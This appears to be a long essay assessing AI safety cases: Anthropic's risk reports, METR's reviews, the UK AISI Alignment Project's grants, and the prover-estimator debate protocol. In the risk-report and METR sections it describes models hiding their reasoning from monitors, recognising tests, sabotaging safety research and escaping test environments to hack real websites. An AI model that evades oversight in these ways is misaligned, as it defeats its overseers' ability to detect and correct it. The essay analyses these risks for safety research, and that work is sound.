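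Anthropic's list asks for the first two kinds of evidence, but in looser terms. On interpretability, Anthropic mostly refers readers to another of its teams' blogs and asks for alternative approaches. Its recommendations on control are close to what a safety case needs, and the concern that monitors might fail at the worst time could appear in one unchanged. The list overlaps least with the third sketch. Anthropic's formal description of a faulty reward explains how training could encourage bad habits, but no heading covers how a developer would show that a particular training process had not done so.

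Anthropic doesn't mention the sketches when it explains how it made the list. The list resembles the sketches closely enough that members of the same team may well have had them in mind. But the questions in both documents were already common among safety researchers, so the resemblance is weak evidence that one influenced the other.

### From hypothetical sketches to risk reports

A risk report is a developer's published argument about how much risk its current models pose, and why. It is similar in form to a safety case, but concludes with an estimate of risk and covers existing models. Anthropic published a trial version, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in October 2025 as practice for obligations that its policy might later impose. In it, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a very low, but not fully negligible, risk that the company's deployed models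 would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe.

In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025), Bowman described the safety case as the first from a leading developer about misalignment risk. It was 60 pages long and covered nine representative routes to catastrophe. Writing it took six months and required information from hundreds of people.

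Bowman's main lessons were that real deployments had constraints that earlier hypothetical sketches had missed, and that the usual division into capability, alignment and control was inadequate for current models. These models could already do "a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitored them, so a developer could not simply say that they were too weak to be dangerous.

Anthropic therefore combined several partial assurances for each route in the trial report. It assessed how much reassurance came from the model's capabilities, the model's goals and tendencies, the company's ability to detect and respond to bad behaviour, and factors specific to that route. The evidence was reassuring about plans that a model would have to carry out reliably and unnoticed for a long time, but much less so about harm from a single action. The debate sketch has the same difficulty with high-stakes settings.

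In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) introduced a third version of its policy, which made risk reports a regular requirement. That month's *Risk Report* already had numbered claims, including a discussion of training incentives that resembles the third of the 2024 sketches. The August 2026 *Risk Report* makes eight main claims about misalignment, some with several levels of supporting claims. In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026).

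The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz went through the argument claim by claim in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic divides misalignment into three kinds: what it already knows about, unknown misalignment that would show up across a wide range of situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. The risk from each kind is then

risk = *p* × *h* × *u*

where *p* is the probability that the misalignment exists, *h* is the harm to expect if it does, and *u* is the fraction of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. The total risk is the sum of the three.

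As Mowshowitz says, this is an accounting identity, so it is true whatever the numbers are. Its usefulness depends on whether anyone can estimate the numbers and on how they are connected. Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*. Its evidence is that the models are bad at reasoning without writing it down, at leaving things out of their written reasoning, and at disguising what they do. Anthropic acknowledges that if this claim is false, many of its other claims fail too.

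As an invented example, suppose there is a 2% chance (*p*) that a model has severe misalignment that nobody has noticed, and that safeguards would fail to prevent half of the resulting harm (*u*). Then *p* × *u* is 1%. If the model is good at hiding its reasoning, its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence against misalignment, so *p* might rise to 10%. It can also evade monitoring more easily, so *u* might rise to 90%. The product is then 9%, nine times the original risk, although the potential harm has not changed. Research on covert capabilities would therefore improve several parts of the argument at once.

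The report's section on its own limitations can serve as a rough research agenda. Anthropic lists four limitations: its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, models might recognise tests more often than it believes, and some context-dependent misalignment might be more harmful and harder to find than it expects. Each is a possible defeater of a stated claim. Research on any of them would pass the test for a derived agenda much more easily than most items on the 2025 list.

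The limitations a developer lists are an incomplete guide, though, because the developer also made the argument. Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's claim that it has considered enough routes to harm. Anthropic names eight, including sabotage of safety research, secret copies of a model and interference with decisions in major governments. Mowshowitz argues that ruling out these eight is not good evidence about an unexpected ninth, since Anthropic had the eight in mind when it designed its defences. Anthropic's definition of misalignment also leaves out honest mistakes and carelessness, and Mowshowitz thinks recent incidents at OpenAI show that such incidental harm matters.

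In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra argues that companies do not make structured, standardised safety claims that outsiders could cleanly verify or refute, and that nobody has settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Anthropic's August report is structured, but one of its claims is that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to limit the harm from unknown pervasive misalignment, and it is hard to imagine a single result that would disprove this. Vague claims are a problem for research agendas as well as for auditors, because a researcher who cannot refute a claim also cannot tell when there is enough evidence for it.

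### What METR accepted and what it found missing

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the August report's argument about misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026, but not for all of Anthropic's reasons. They were persuaded mainly by the models' limited capabilities rather than by the company's safeguards or alignment training.

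They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and could not run their own tests of its claims, so their complaint that evidence is missing applies to the report and not necessarily to everything Anthropic knows. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

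In the terms of a safety case, METR accepted the inability argument and found large gaps in the arguments from trustworthiness and control. Inability arguments weaken as models become more capable, so the argument METR accepted is the one Anthropic can least expect to keep using. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, suggests how quickly this can happen. It covers the risk that AI dangerously speeds up AI research. METR had much better access for this second review, including extensive non-public data. It again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

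METR's most useful criticism for a research agenda is that Anthropic's methods might not detect a higher risk. A test is informative only if a dangerous model would probably fail it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and that an assessment passes 90% of safe models. If it also passes 60% of dangerous models, a pass lowers the chance of danger only from 10% to about 7%. If it passes just 5% of dangerous models, a pass lowers the chance to about 0.6%.

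Researchers can estimate that rate by training models to be dangerous in known ways and then assessing them, as Grosse's 2024 sketches described. The August report includes apparently similar evidence from adversarially designed training. Anthropic concluded from it that unknown pervasive misalignment was "somewhat unlikely", which is weaker than the "very unlikely" in its overall claim. Further experiments could narrow that gap, although a model that developers misaligned on purpose may be easier to catch than one that became misaligned by accident.

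METR already had some reason for doubt. In three incidents during evaluations at Anthropic, models with unintended internet access hacked real websites. According to Mowshowitz, the company did not notice until it carried out a large review of past tests, prompted by events at OpenAI. Anthropic's argument relies partly on the idea that a model planning serious harm would have to think about it often enough to get caught at least once. The fact that nobody caught these three attacks at the time is direct evidence against that idea, even if the models were not pursuing a hidden goal.

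### Whether research plans have responded

Anthropic has research plans that are formally connected to its risk reports. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires it to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets public goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. By April 2026, Anthropic had met two of these goals. It had launched a group of "moonshot" research projects and finished an internal report on how keeping more data could improve its safeguards.

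One completed goal comes close to a derived research item. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a plan from 19 February 2026 to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic already paid hundreds of outsiders to look for jailbreaks, but it expected to face more sophisticated attackers. It therefore aimed for a method at least as good as all those outsiders combined at defeating its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. It was moderately confident of finishing by January 2027, and finished in October 2026.

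This goal has a measurable endpoint and a clear purpose, which is to support the claim that the safeguards would withstand an attack. The 2025 list mostly lacks both. However, success is measured against the outside participants, not the attackers the company is worried about. A method could beat hundreds of amateurs and still miss what a well-funded state would find. Anthropic set the goal in the same month as its February report and well before METR's reviews, so it cannot be a response to those reviews.

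Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) links research to a safety argument more directly. It assesses Claude Mythos Preview and puts the risk at very low but higher than for earlier models. At the end, Anthropic says it hopes to account for models' growing ability to subvert its measures, extend the coverage of its internal monitoring, and reduce concerning behaviour during training. These plans are derived from the safety argument in the ordinary sense, because they are meant to repair specific parts of it, but they are too brief to count as a research agenda.

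Incidents are the best-documented influence on what Anthropic does. In its August 2026 post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company says it began its own investigation in July after OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped a sealed test environment. While its evaluations were paused, Anthropic built a system to detect and block such attempts as they happen, and ran automated monitors over records of recent tests. The post documents both the cause and the response, with no safety case linking them. Cotra adds that Anthropic and OpenAI both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after the incidents.

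Anthropic's interpretability team changed its research agenda the most. For years it had tried to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking the networks into interpretable components and describing how those components interact. On 3 December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that the team now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team wants to detect misalignment that models do not express in words, find the causes of unwanted behaviour, and continue basic research on how models think and generalise.

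Lindsey's reasons closely match the weak points of the August report. As models become more capable, they may do more of their thinking internally, which would let people catch fewer problems by reading what a model writes. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. In August, Anthropic had cited its models' weakness at this as part of its evidence that they lacked covert capabilities. Less than four months later, the company had a model to which that evidence applied less. METR had accepted Anthropic's conclusion mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, so its basis for doing so is also weaker, at least for the new model.

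Even so, this looks more like resemblance than influence. Lindsey says the change took place over the past year, and attributes it to measurements of new models and a growing need to investigate incidents, including the one at AISI. METR published its review less than seven weeks before the announcement, so the review cannot have started the change. The trial risk report of October 2025 came early enough to have played a part, and some of the team's colleagues must have struggled with the same weak evidence while writing it. But the incidents and the model's test results would have been good reasons for the change even if nobody had written a risk report.

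Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025, describes the team's move over the previous year from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that it considered critical to AI going well. The team chooses problems partly by comparative advantage and measures its progress with experiments. Most of the move took place before Anthropic had published even its trial report. Slow progress on full explanations and the growing need for usable tools are enough to explain why two teams at rival companies, with broadly the same ambition, both turned to more immediate problems.

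The new work could still supply evidence that Anthropic's safety argument lacks. The interpretability team has found it difficult to fully explain a model's mechanisms, but has had more success translating internal activity into text, and Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools that do this. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Grosse's 2024 interpretability sketch would need that reliability, because it relies on looking inside a model to rule out sabotage. Developers still cannot make that argument, although their interpretability tools have improved since 2024.

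## From problem list to grants in the Alignment Project

AISI's alignment team published its list of problems in May 2025. The Alignment Project, an international fund that AISI leads, opened on 30 July with more than £15 million, which allowed the team to fund work on those problems. Its first backers included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences, ARIA and the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

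Members of the same team wrote the debate sketch, turned it into a list of problems and ran the fund, so the grants are probably the best test so far of whether a safety case can guide research funding. However, the sketch led to grants only indirectly, because AISI had to rewrite the problems as a call for proposals and then choose among the researchers who applied.

### A call arranged by discipline

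AISI organised the call by academic discipline rather than by the claims in its sketch, such as those about training convergence and the accuracy of human judges. The topics range from computational complexity and cryptography to economics and cognitive science, according to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. In *Our priority research areas*, AISI suggests that researchers go straight to their own field instead of reading the whole call.

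The call was divided by discipline partly to recruit outside specialists, whom the alignment team wanted to fill the gaps in its sketches. In *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, Irving (2025) told users of Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, that a core theme of the fund was to get more experts in complexity theory, learning dynamics and software verification working on safety, including people who had never worked on it before.

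AISI also said that it had deliberately concentrated on areas it thought AI safety researchers underrated. But a neglected area doesn't necessarily fill a gap in a safety case, and a safety case may need more work in an area that is already popular. For example, many researchers already study how to draw out a model's hidden abilities, but an inability argument still depends on them getting better at it.

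Applicants did not have to choose a question from the call. AISI welcomed other projects that addressed either of its two broad challenges: preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, and designing systems that do not attempt them. It suggested looking for ideas in lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. Anthropic did not derive its list from a safety case, so a project could be eligible for funding without any connection to one.

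### How a gap reads to a learning theorist

The UK AI Security Institute's *Learning Theory* is the part of the call aimed at people who study how algorithms learn. Its sections on training dynamics, generalisation and scalable oversight contain 26 numbered questions. Two cite the debate sketch and about five deal with gaps in it, all under scalable oversight. Other questions have much less to do with any safety case, such as why a few values inside a language model grow far larger than the rest.

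A gap in a safety case can change when it is turned into a research question. For example, the sketch's first key claim is that neither debater could do much better by switching policies. In the call, AISI explains that guarantees about debate hold only if training converges well enough, then asks whether learning theory can detect that a model is at a *local minimum*, a point that no small change improves, although a large one might.

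A learning theorist can start on this question without knowing anything about debate. Elsewhere in the call, AISI suggests possible tools, such as the local learning coefficient, a quantity from singular learning theory that researchers can track during training.

Even a correct test for local minima might be of little use to the safety case. Suppose a debater wins 70% of its debates, and no small change to its strategy helps. The debater is close to equilibrium and the claim survives if the best strategy it has never tried would win 71%, but the claim fails if that strategy would win 95%. The test gives the same result in both cases. The safety case needs an upper limit on how much reward the debater is missing, and measuring that was on the May list.

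The idea of a minimum also fits a game badly. Suppose one debater chooses a number x and the other chooses y, and the score is

f(x, y) = x² − y²

The first debater chooses x to lower the score f, and the second chooses y to raise it. The point x = 0, y = 0 is an equilibrium because neither debater can do better by changing its own number. But it isn't a minimum of f, because the score falls when y moves away from zero. A method built for ordinary training, in which one model lowers one loss, would need some adaptation before it applied to debate.

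The question about local minima also leaves out the suspected cause, that the debaters haven't tried some good strategies. Debaters learn from what they try, but a theorist who reads only this question might assume a fixed set of training data. AISI asks separately, under training dynamics, how training behaves when a model's own choices change its data, but that question doesn't mention debate. Two grantees could each answer one of these questions well and still leave the problem in debate unsolved.

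A careful applicant could recover most of this, because the question about local minima cites the sketch. Other claims also survived the translation better:

| Claim in the debate sketch | Question in the learning theory call | What is missing from the question |
|---|---|---|
| Training has reached an equilibrium | Can learning theory detect whether a model is at a local minimum? | How much reward the debaters are missing, and whether untried strategies are the cause |
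| The error rate holds in use | Can developers keep the error rate at ε after deployment? | Very little |
| The setting tolerates the remaining errors | Can developers restrict what a system does in the ε of cases where it errs? | How many bad actions sabotage takes, and whether the errors cluster |

The second and third rows improve on the May list, which had little on either claim. The call also includes the question of how much harm a system's mistakes could do if an adversary had a given amount of influence over it. This question is closer to the missing estimate of Z, the number of bad actions that sabotage requires, than anything on the May list.

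AISI seems to have kept using the safety argument while it wrote the call, at least in the part on scalable oversight. It said that some subjects were covered in more detail because its teams and collaborators had worked on them more, which was also why so many of the alignment questions were about debate.

### How AISI chose the projects

The selection process had two stages, which UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets out. Applicants first described their problem and proposed solution in no more than 500 words, chose the research area that fitted best, and outlined their deliverables and budget. AISI judged these proposals on five criteria:

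- *Relevance*: the research should serve the fund's objectives, preferably by addressing one of its research priorities.
- *Feasibility*: the team should have a realistic method, timetable and budget.
- *Innovation*: the work should be original and more than an incremental improvement.
- *Actionability*: it should have tangible outputs and a route to practical use.
- *Team*: the researchers should have the expertise and resources to deliver it.

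AISI does not mention safety cases in the guidance, and closing a gap in one was not a criterion. The closest criterion was relevance, under which an applicant can explain how the project advances the research priorities, fills gaps in existing knowledge or offers practical insights. Filling a gap in existing knowledge is a much broader test than closing a gap in a safety case, and almost any decent research proposal meets it.

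The innovation criterion could count against some useful projects. Suppose one group has shown that one kind of debate is stable on a single family of models. A developer who wanted to rely on that result would need somebody to repeat the experiment on other models, with harder questions and different judges. These replications might strengthen the safety case more than a new theory would, but they are close to the incremental work that AISI asked applicants to go beyond.

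The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Only about one in eight applicants passed the first stage and six in ten passed the second, so most were rejected on their short first proposals. Before it knew how many applications would arrive, AISI had planned to send out the first results a week after the deadline.

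Each shortlisted team then spent about four weeks improving its proposal with an expert, called a research sponsor. They discussed the budget, the plan and the project's "theory of change", or how the research would eventually make AI safer. A sponsor from the alignment team could easily have asked which claim in a safety case a result would support. If safety cases influenced the selection at all, they most likely did so in these discussions, but the discussions were private.

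Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. Under the guidance, this panel is independent of the sponsors. This is sensible because a sponsor who has spent a month on a proposal may become attached to it. It also means that the final assessors had not helped to shape the project's purpose.

Each funder could also apply its own criteria. In Canada, the research organisation CIFAR runs the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme, which funded four projects. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute that employs two of the grantees, reports that all four hold CIFAR research chairs. The two at Amii each receive $165,000 for one year, with an option to extend for another.

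AISI pays grantees monthly in arrears as they report on agreed milestones. At the end, its staff review a final report to see whether the project achieved the outcomes in its grant agreement. The guidance doesn't include a step for checking whether a gap in a safety case now has evidence, so a project could meet every milestone without strengthening the case's argument.

### What the fund paid for

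By February 2026, the fund had grown to £27 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and other new partners included Microsoft and Australia's AI Safety Institute. The 60 winning projects came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. If the whole £27 million went to the 60 projects, the average grant was £450,000.

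The classification below covers only ten projects with public descriptions, because AISI's full list of awards was not available. AISI describes three of them, the researchers' institutions describe six, and the tenth is known from an acknowledgement in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*.

Each project falls into one of three groups. A project *addresses a named gap* if its description raises the same question as a gap or defeater in a published safety case, sketch or template. It *could supply evidence* if its results might support a claim in one of those documents, but nobody had named the project's question as a gap. It has *no visible link* if someone would have to invent a claim for its results to support.

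| Project | Nearest claim in a written safety argument | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting misalignment through continued training (Kong) | The error rate holds in use | Named gap |
| Models' awareness of being tested (Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko and Geiping) | The model is not holding back in tests | Named gap |
| Measuring rare failures (Jiang) | The remaining errors are tolerable | Could supply evidence |
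| More predictable training (Silverstein and Ganguli) | Training has reached an equilibrium | Could supply evidence |
| Scientist AI (LawZero) | The system is honest | Could supply evidence |
| A mathematical model of misalignment (Van Roy) | Training does not reward sabotage | Could supply evidence |
| Data for learning honest preferences (Duchi, Van Roy and Johari) | Human judges are accurate enough | Could supply evidence |
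| Rules, incentives and memory for AI systems (Bergemann, Morris and colleagues) | Separate runs cannot pool their errors | Could supply evidence |
| Alignment midtraining | Good behaviour in training carries over to use | Could supply evidence |
| Designing human-AI interactions (Smolin and Dworczak) | None | No visible link |

Two projects address a named gap, seven could supply evidence and one has no visible link.

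Linglong Kong's project at Amii is the best match for the debate sketch. After deployment, a model may learn to cheat on its tasks or drift from its original purpose. Kong will test whether a statistical form of continued training can correct these problems as they happen. The sketch's third claim relies on continued training to keep the system honest, so a failure would count against that claim. A success would be weaker evidence for it, because the sketch assumes that the continued training uses rewards from debate.

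The second match, which is unrelated to debate, concerns models deliberately failing tests. Goemans and colleagues had already listed this as a defeater in their template for an inability argument. A model has to recognise a test before it can deliberately fail it, and ELLIS Institute (2026), a German research centre, says its grant will pay five researchers for two years to study whether models can detect that they are being tested.

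The borderline cases are mostly projects that study related questions. At Amii, Bei Jiang will adapt statistical tools from other fields that deal with rare events to measure failures too infrequent for ordinary tests to catch. This might show whether a model's error rate is as low as its developer believes. But the debate sketch gets its error rate from a proof and from evidence of convergence, and has no gap that a direct measurement would fill.

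Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, at Stanford, are working on an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. With current optimisers, it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions training will reach. They are designing theirs so that its behaviour follows a known probability distribution. In principle, that might let a developer calculate the chance that training has settled on a bad solution. The public description doesn't cover whether the optimiser would also reveal strategies that a debater has never tried.

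LawZero, a nonprofit that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded, is building an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, and LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible. This resembles the division between prover and estimator in AISI's version of debate. But it is a rival design with its own safety argument, so success would not fill a hole in the debate sketch. (Bengio is also on the fund's advisory board. AISI describes the board's job as guiding the fund's direction, and says that reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals.)

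Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two of the awards, both to Stanford groups. In one, Benjamin Van Roy will build a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system. In the other, John Duchi leads a study of what data AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences. Duchi's study sounds like the problem of human error in debate, but preferences are largely about values, and Buhl and colleagues excluded questions that depend on value judgements.

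The economists' awards have the loosest connection. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues will study the incentives around AI systems, including what happens when designers make a system forget. Their work could bear on the debate sketch, which relies on resetting the data centre between runs, but AISI's description does not suggest that anyone had this use in mind. TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026), which announces the other economics award, gives little more than a title, so the empty entry in the table may only reflect a short press notice.

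*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) is about training that developers add between a model's initial training and its final fine-tuning to make good behaviour generalise better. A trustworthiness argument depends on this generalisation, whichever oversight method it uses.

The count of two depends on how strictly one reads the rule. Only Kong's project qualifies if the debate sketch is the only safety case counted. A looser reading that includes neighbouring questions would add Jiang's project and the Stanford optimiser, for a total of four. On any of these readings, most of the ten projects are compatible with a safety case, but few trace back to such a case.

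None of the ten is publicly described as a study of debate itself, stability or obfuscated arguments, even though these dominated the May list. The fund may still have supported work on them. If six of the 60 projects were on those subjects, a random sample of ten would miss all six about one time in three. If 15 were, it would miss them all about 4% of the time. The sample also isn't random, since AISI chose three examples to show the fund's range, and press offices may find awards on complexity theory hard to publicise.

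Some evidence suggests that the original aim survived among the fund's advisers. The UK AI Security Institute quotes two of them, the computer scientists Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, praising the project for seeking provable guarantees of alignment. The debate sketch depends on such guarantees.

### How this compares with other funding

The fund was large for its field when it opened. Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), then the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The Alignment Project's initial £15 million was worth about $20 million, and the later £27 million about $36 million. These sums cover more than one year of work, so the comparison somewhat overstates the fund's relative size. ARIA's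 Safeguarded AI programme was still more than twice as big.

It is harder to say whether the fund supports a different mix of research. Arb Research tried to include early-stage ideas in its 2025 review of technical AI safety work, but says it mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning work that researchers can already write up as a paper. The review lists 18 papers on making models unlearn information, 17 on monitoring their written reasoning, and six on the learning-theoretic agenda, an attempt to build a mathematical theory of agents and of what it means for two of them to be aligned.

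Those counts support AISI's view that some theoretical areas get little attention, though they may understate theoretical work, since a theorist may spend two years on one paper while an experimental group publishes five. Six of the ten projects in the table rely mainly on economics, statistics or mathematical modelling. AISI seems to have reached the disciplines it wanted, as one would expect from how it arranged the call.

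Other funders have organized their calls for proposals by risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, runs the AI Safety Fund, which sought proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents and synthetic content. *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports awards of more than $5 million to 11 grantees, an average of roughly $450,000. One grantee, Apollo Research, is building monitors that detect scheming by AI agents without examining the agents' internal workings.

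A control argument needs evidence that monitors catch misbehaviour, so Apollo's project would do at least as well under the sorting rule as most of the Alignment Project's awards. A funder can evidently fund evidence that a safety case needs without starting from a safety case. The debate sketch made a difference only if AISI funded more of this evidence than a call organised by risk would have, and there are too few public descriptions to tell.

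The Alignment Project divided its call according to who might apply, but ARIA divided its programme according to what its argument needed, so ARIA's grants are easier to trace. ARIA's *Funded projects* shows teams that include specialists in category theory (a branch of mathematics that describes how structures fit together), formal verification and the social side of AI, which match parts of the guarantee that ARIA originally wanted.

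AISI's smaller grants did not come from safety cases either. Its Challenge Fund, launched in March 2025, offers grants of £50,000 to £200,000 for research on four AI security challenges, including attacks on safeguards and failures in critical infrastructure. An earlier programme on systemic risks funded 20 projects. Like most of AISI's research areas, both programmes start from threats to society.

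### What grantees would have done without the money

Even a perfect match between a grant and a gap would not prove that the fund changed anyone's research. A researcher may have already planned the project and described it in AISI's terms to win the money. Applicants had good reason to do this, since 800 of them were competing for 60 grants and the form asked each to choose a research area.

AISI tried to address this problem in the Challenge Fund, where proposals should offer research that would not otherwise happen, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Grants*. The Alignment Project's five criteria include no such requirement. Adding one would not have solved the problem, because applicants have little incentive to admit that their work would go ahead without a grant.

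Some grantees had clearly started their work before the fund existed or had other support. Silverstein had already helped to develop the optimiser that the Stanford grant will test at larger scale, and the midtraining researchers also had money from Coefficient Giving. In these cases, a grant may have made the project bigger or faster without changing its subject. The fund more plausibly changed what the economists work on, if it brought them into alignment research, but the announcements don't describe what they were planning to do instead.

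OpenAI says that its £5.6 million did not influence the selection process and only increased the number of already vetted projects that the fund could support. At the average grant size, that amount pays for about 12 projects. All the money that arrived after the launch, about £12 million, pays for about 27. The original £15 million would have covered roughly 33, so the later money may have nearly doubled the number of awards, though some of the additional projects might have found another funder.

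The 41 shortlisted teams that did not win a grant would be a useful comparison group. They passed the same first stage and worked with the same sponsors, and some must have come close to winning. Anyone with the list could check after two years how many had done the work without the grant.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 24 of the 60 funded teams (40%) and 10 of the 41 unfunded ones (24%) publish research on a named gap. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the grants would account for the difference of about 16 percentage points, or nine of the 24 projects. The true figure would probably be lower, since AISI picked the stronger proposals and stronger teams publish more with or without a grant. Comparing only the teams just above and just below the cut-off would reduce this bias but leave very few teams to compare.

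Money might not have been the main constraint, either. In *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, Irving and the other founders write that a shortage of experienced researchers to join founding teams is one limit on how much funders can spend on alignment. If so, a grant to an established safety group may mostly move its staff from one safety problem to another. That could still be valuable if the new problem is more important, which a safety case is supposed to help a funder judge. A grant that brings in a statistician from outside the field also adds a researcher to it.

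### The second round that did not open

When AISI announced the awards in February 2026, it said applications for another round would open in the summer. Its website still gave that timing in March. By August, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, although AISI expected to offer other academic grants. No second round appears to have opened by early December.

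Irving left in June with other members of the team that ran the fund, but AISI has not publicly linked the change to their departure. A connection is plausible, both because of the timing and because the selection process needed many hours from people who understood alignment theory. In the first round, 101 shortlisted teams each had a research sponsor for about a month, and grantees could also expect an expert to advise them throughout their projects. Having just lost several of its alignment researchers, AISI would have struggled to provide this support again, even with the money.

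AISI as a whole is not short of money. The government announced another £120 million for it in October 2026 (Hürriyet Daily News, *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). The announcement, which followed the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, emphasised cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats, but some of the new money could still go to alignment grants.

Resolution may also become a small source of grants. It has set aside part of its money from Coefficient Giving for outside alignment research and infrastructure shared across the field, but it has not said how it will choose the projects.

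## What research on the named problems has found

The debate sketch relied on an unpublished proof. The proof appeared in June 2025, a month after the sketch, and contained an error that three other theorists have since corrected. Experiments on how well people and AI systems judge debates have been less encouraging for the sketch.

### Obfuscated arguments and prover-estimator debate

Barnes described the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020, before the sketch was written. Buhl and colleagues changed the standard for solving it by asking for a proof that a debate protocol gives the same answers as the full tree of arguments, whichever protocol a developer uses. Irving and others were already working on such a proof.

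Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difficulty with prime numbers in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Suppose x is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that x is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that x is prime, divides the candidates for its smaller factor into, say, ten ranges, and claims of each range that it contains no factor. One of these ten claims is false, but neither debater can tell which. Under the older rules the opponent has to pick the false one, so it usually fails. If it guesses right, the dishonest debater divides that range again.

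In prover-estimator debate, the opponent acts as the estimator and can respond without finding the flaw. It can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and add that exactly one is false. The prover must then say which probability is wrong and whether it is too high or too low. If the prover doesn't know which range contains a factor, the range it picks will have no factor nine times in ten, as the estimator said, so the prover gains nothing on average.

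The full protocol has five steps:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks its argument into q subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A trusted random process draws one combination. The prover gains if the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction it predicted, and loses if the result differs in the other direction.
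5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debate moves down a level, starting from the estimator's probability for that subclaim. At the bottom, a human judgement replaces the random draw.

The estimator has to give probabilities for combinations of subclaims because separate probabilities could contradict its other answers. If the ten subclaims about x were independent, all ten would be true 35% of the time, which contradicts the estimator's knowledge that x is not prime.

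With k levels left, the prover's reward is

reward = *a* × (*v* − *p*) / *ρ*ᵏ

where *p* is the estimator's earlier probability for the claim, and *v* is 1 if the drawn combination makes the claim true and 0 if it does not. The prover's prediction *a* is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. If the estimator first gave a claim a 30% chance and then gave probabilities for the subclaims that imply 80%, a prover that said "too low" gains 0.5 on average, before the division by *ρ*ᵏ.

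The number *ρ* measures how sensitive the argument is to small errors. The stakes grow by a factor of *ρ* at each level, so an honest prover can recover its earlier losses once the estimator contradicts itself or the human judge. The prover also gets a small reward at the start if a random draw from the estimator's first probability agrees with the prover's answer. This is the only reward a good estimator cannot take away, and it is larger on average when the prover tells the truth.

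### What the theorem proves

The main theorem guarantees an honest prover an expected reward of at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹ against any estimator, where d is the depth of the debate, if the prover can correctly answer the question and every subclaim and its argument is stable. For any prover, some estimator can hold the average reward to *c*/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹ plus a small error η, where *c* is the share of questions the prover answers correctly. Such an estimator limits a prover that is right 60% of the time to about 60% of what an honest one can earn.

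Brown-Cohen and colleagues then show that the prover answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly once the game reaches a *Stackelberg* equilibrium, in which the prover commits to a strategy first and the other player responds to it. This is close to the guarantee that the sketch needed for its second key claim.

The conditions are strict. Suppose there are six levels, *ρ* is 2, and a developer wants at least 95% of answers to be correct, so ε is 0.01. The prover must then be able to answer all the subclaims, and have a stable argument, on all but about 8 questions in 100,000.

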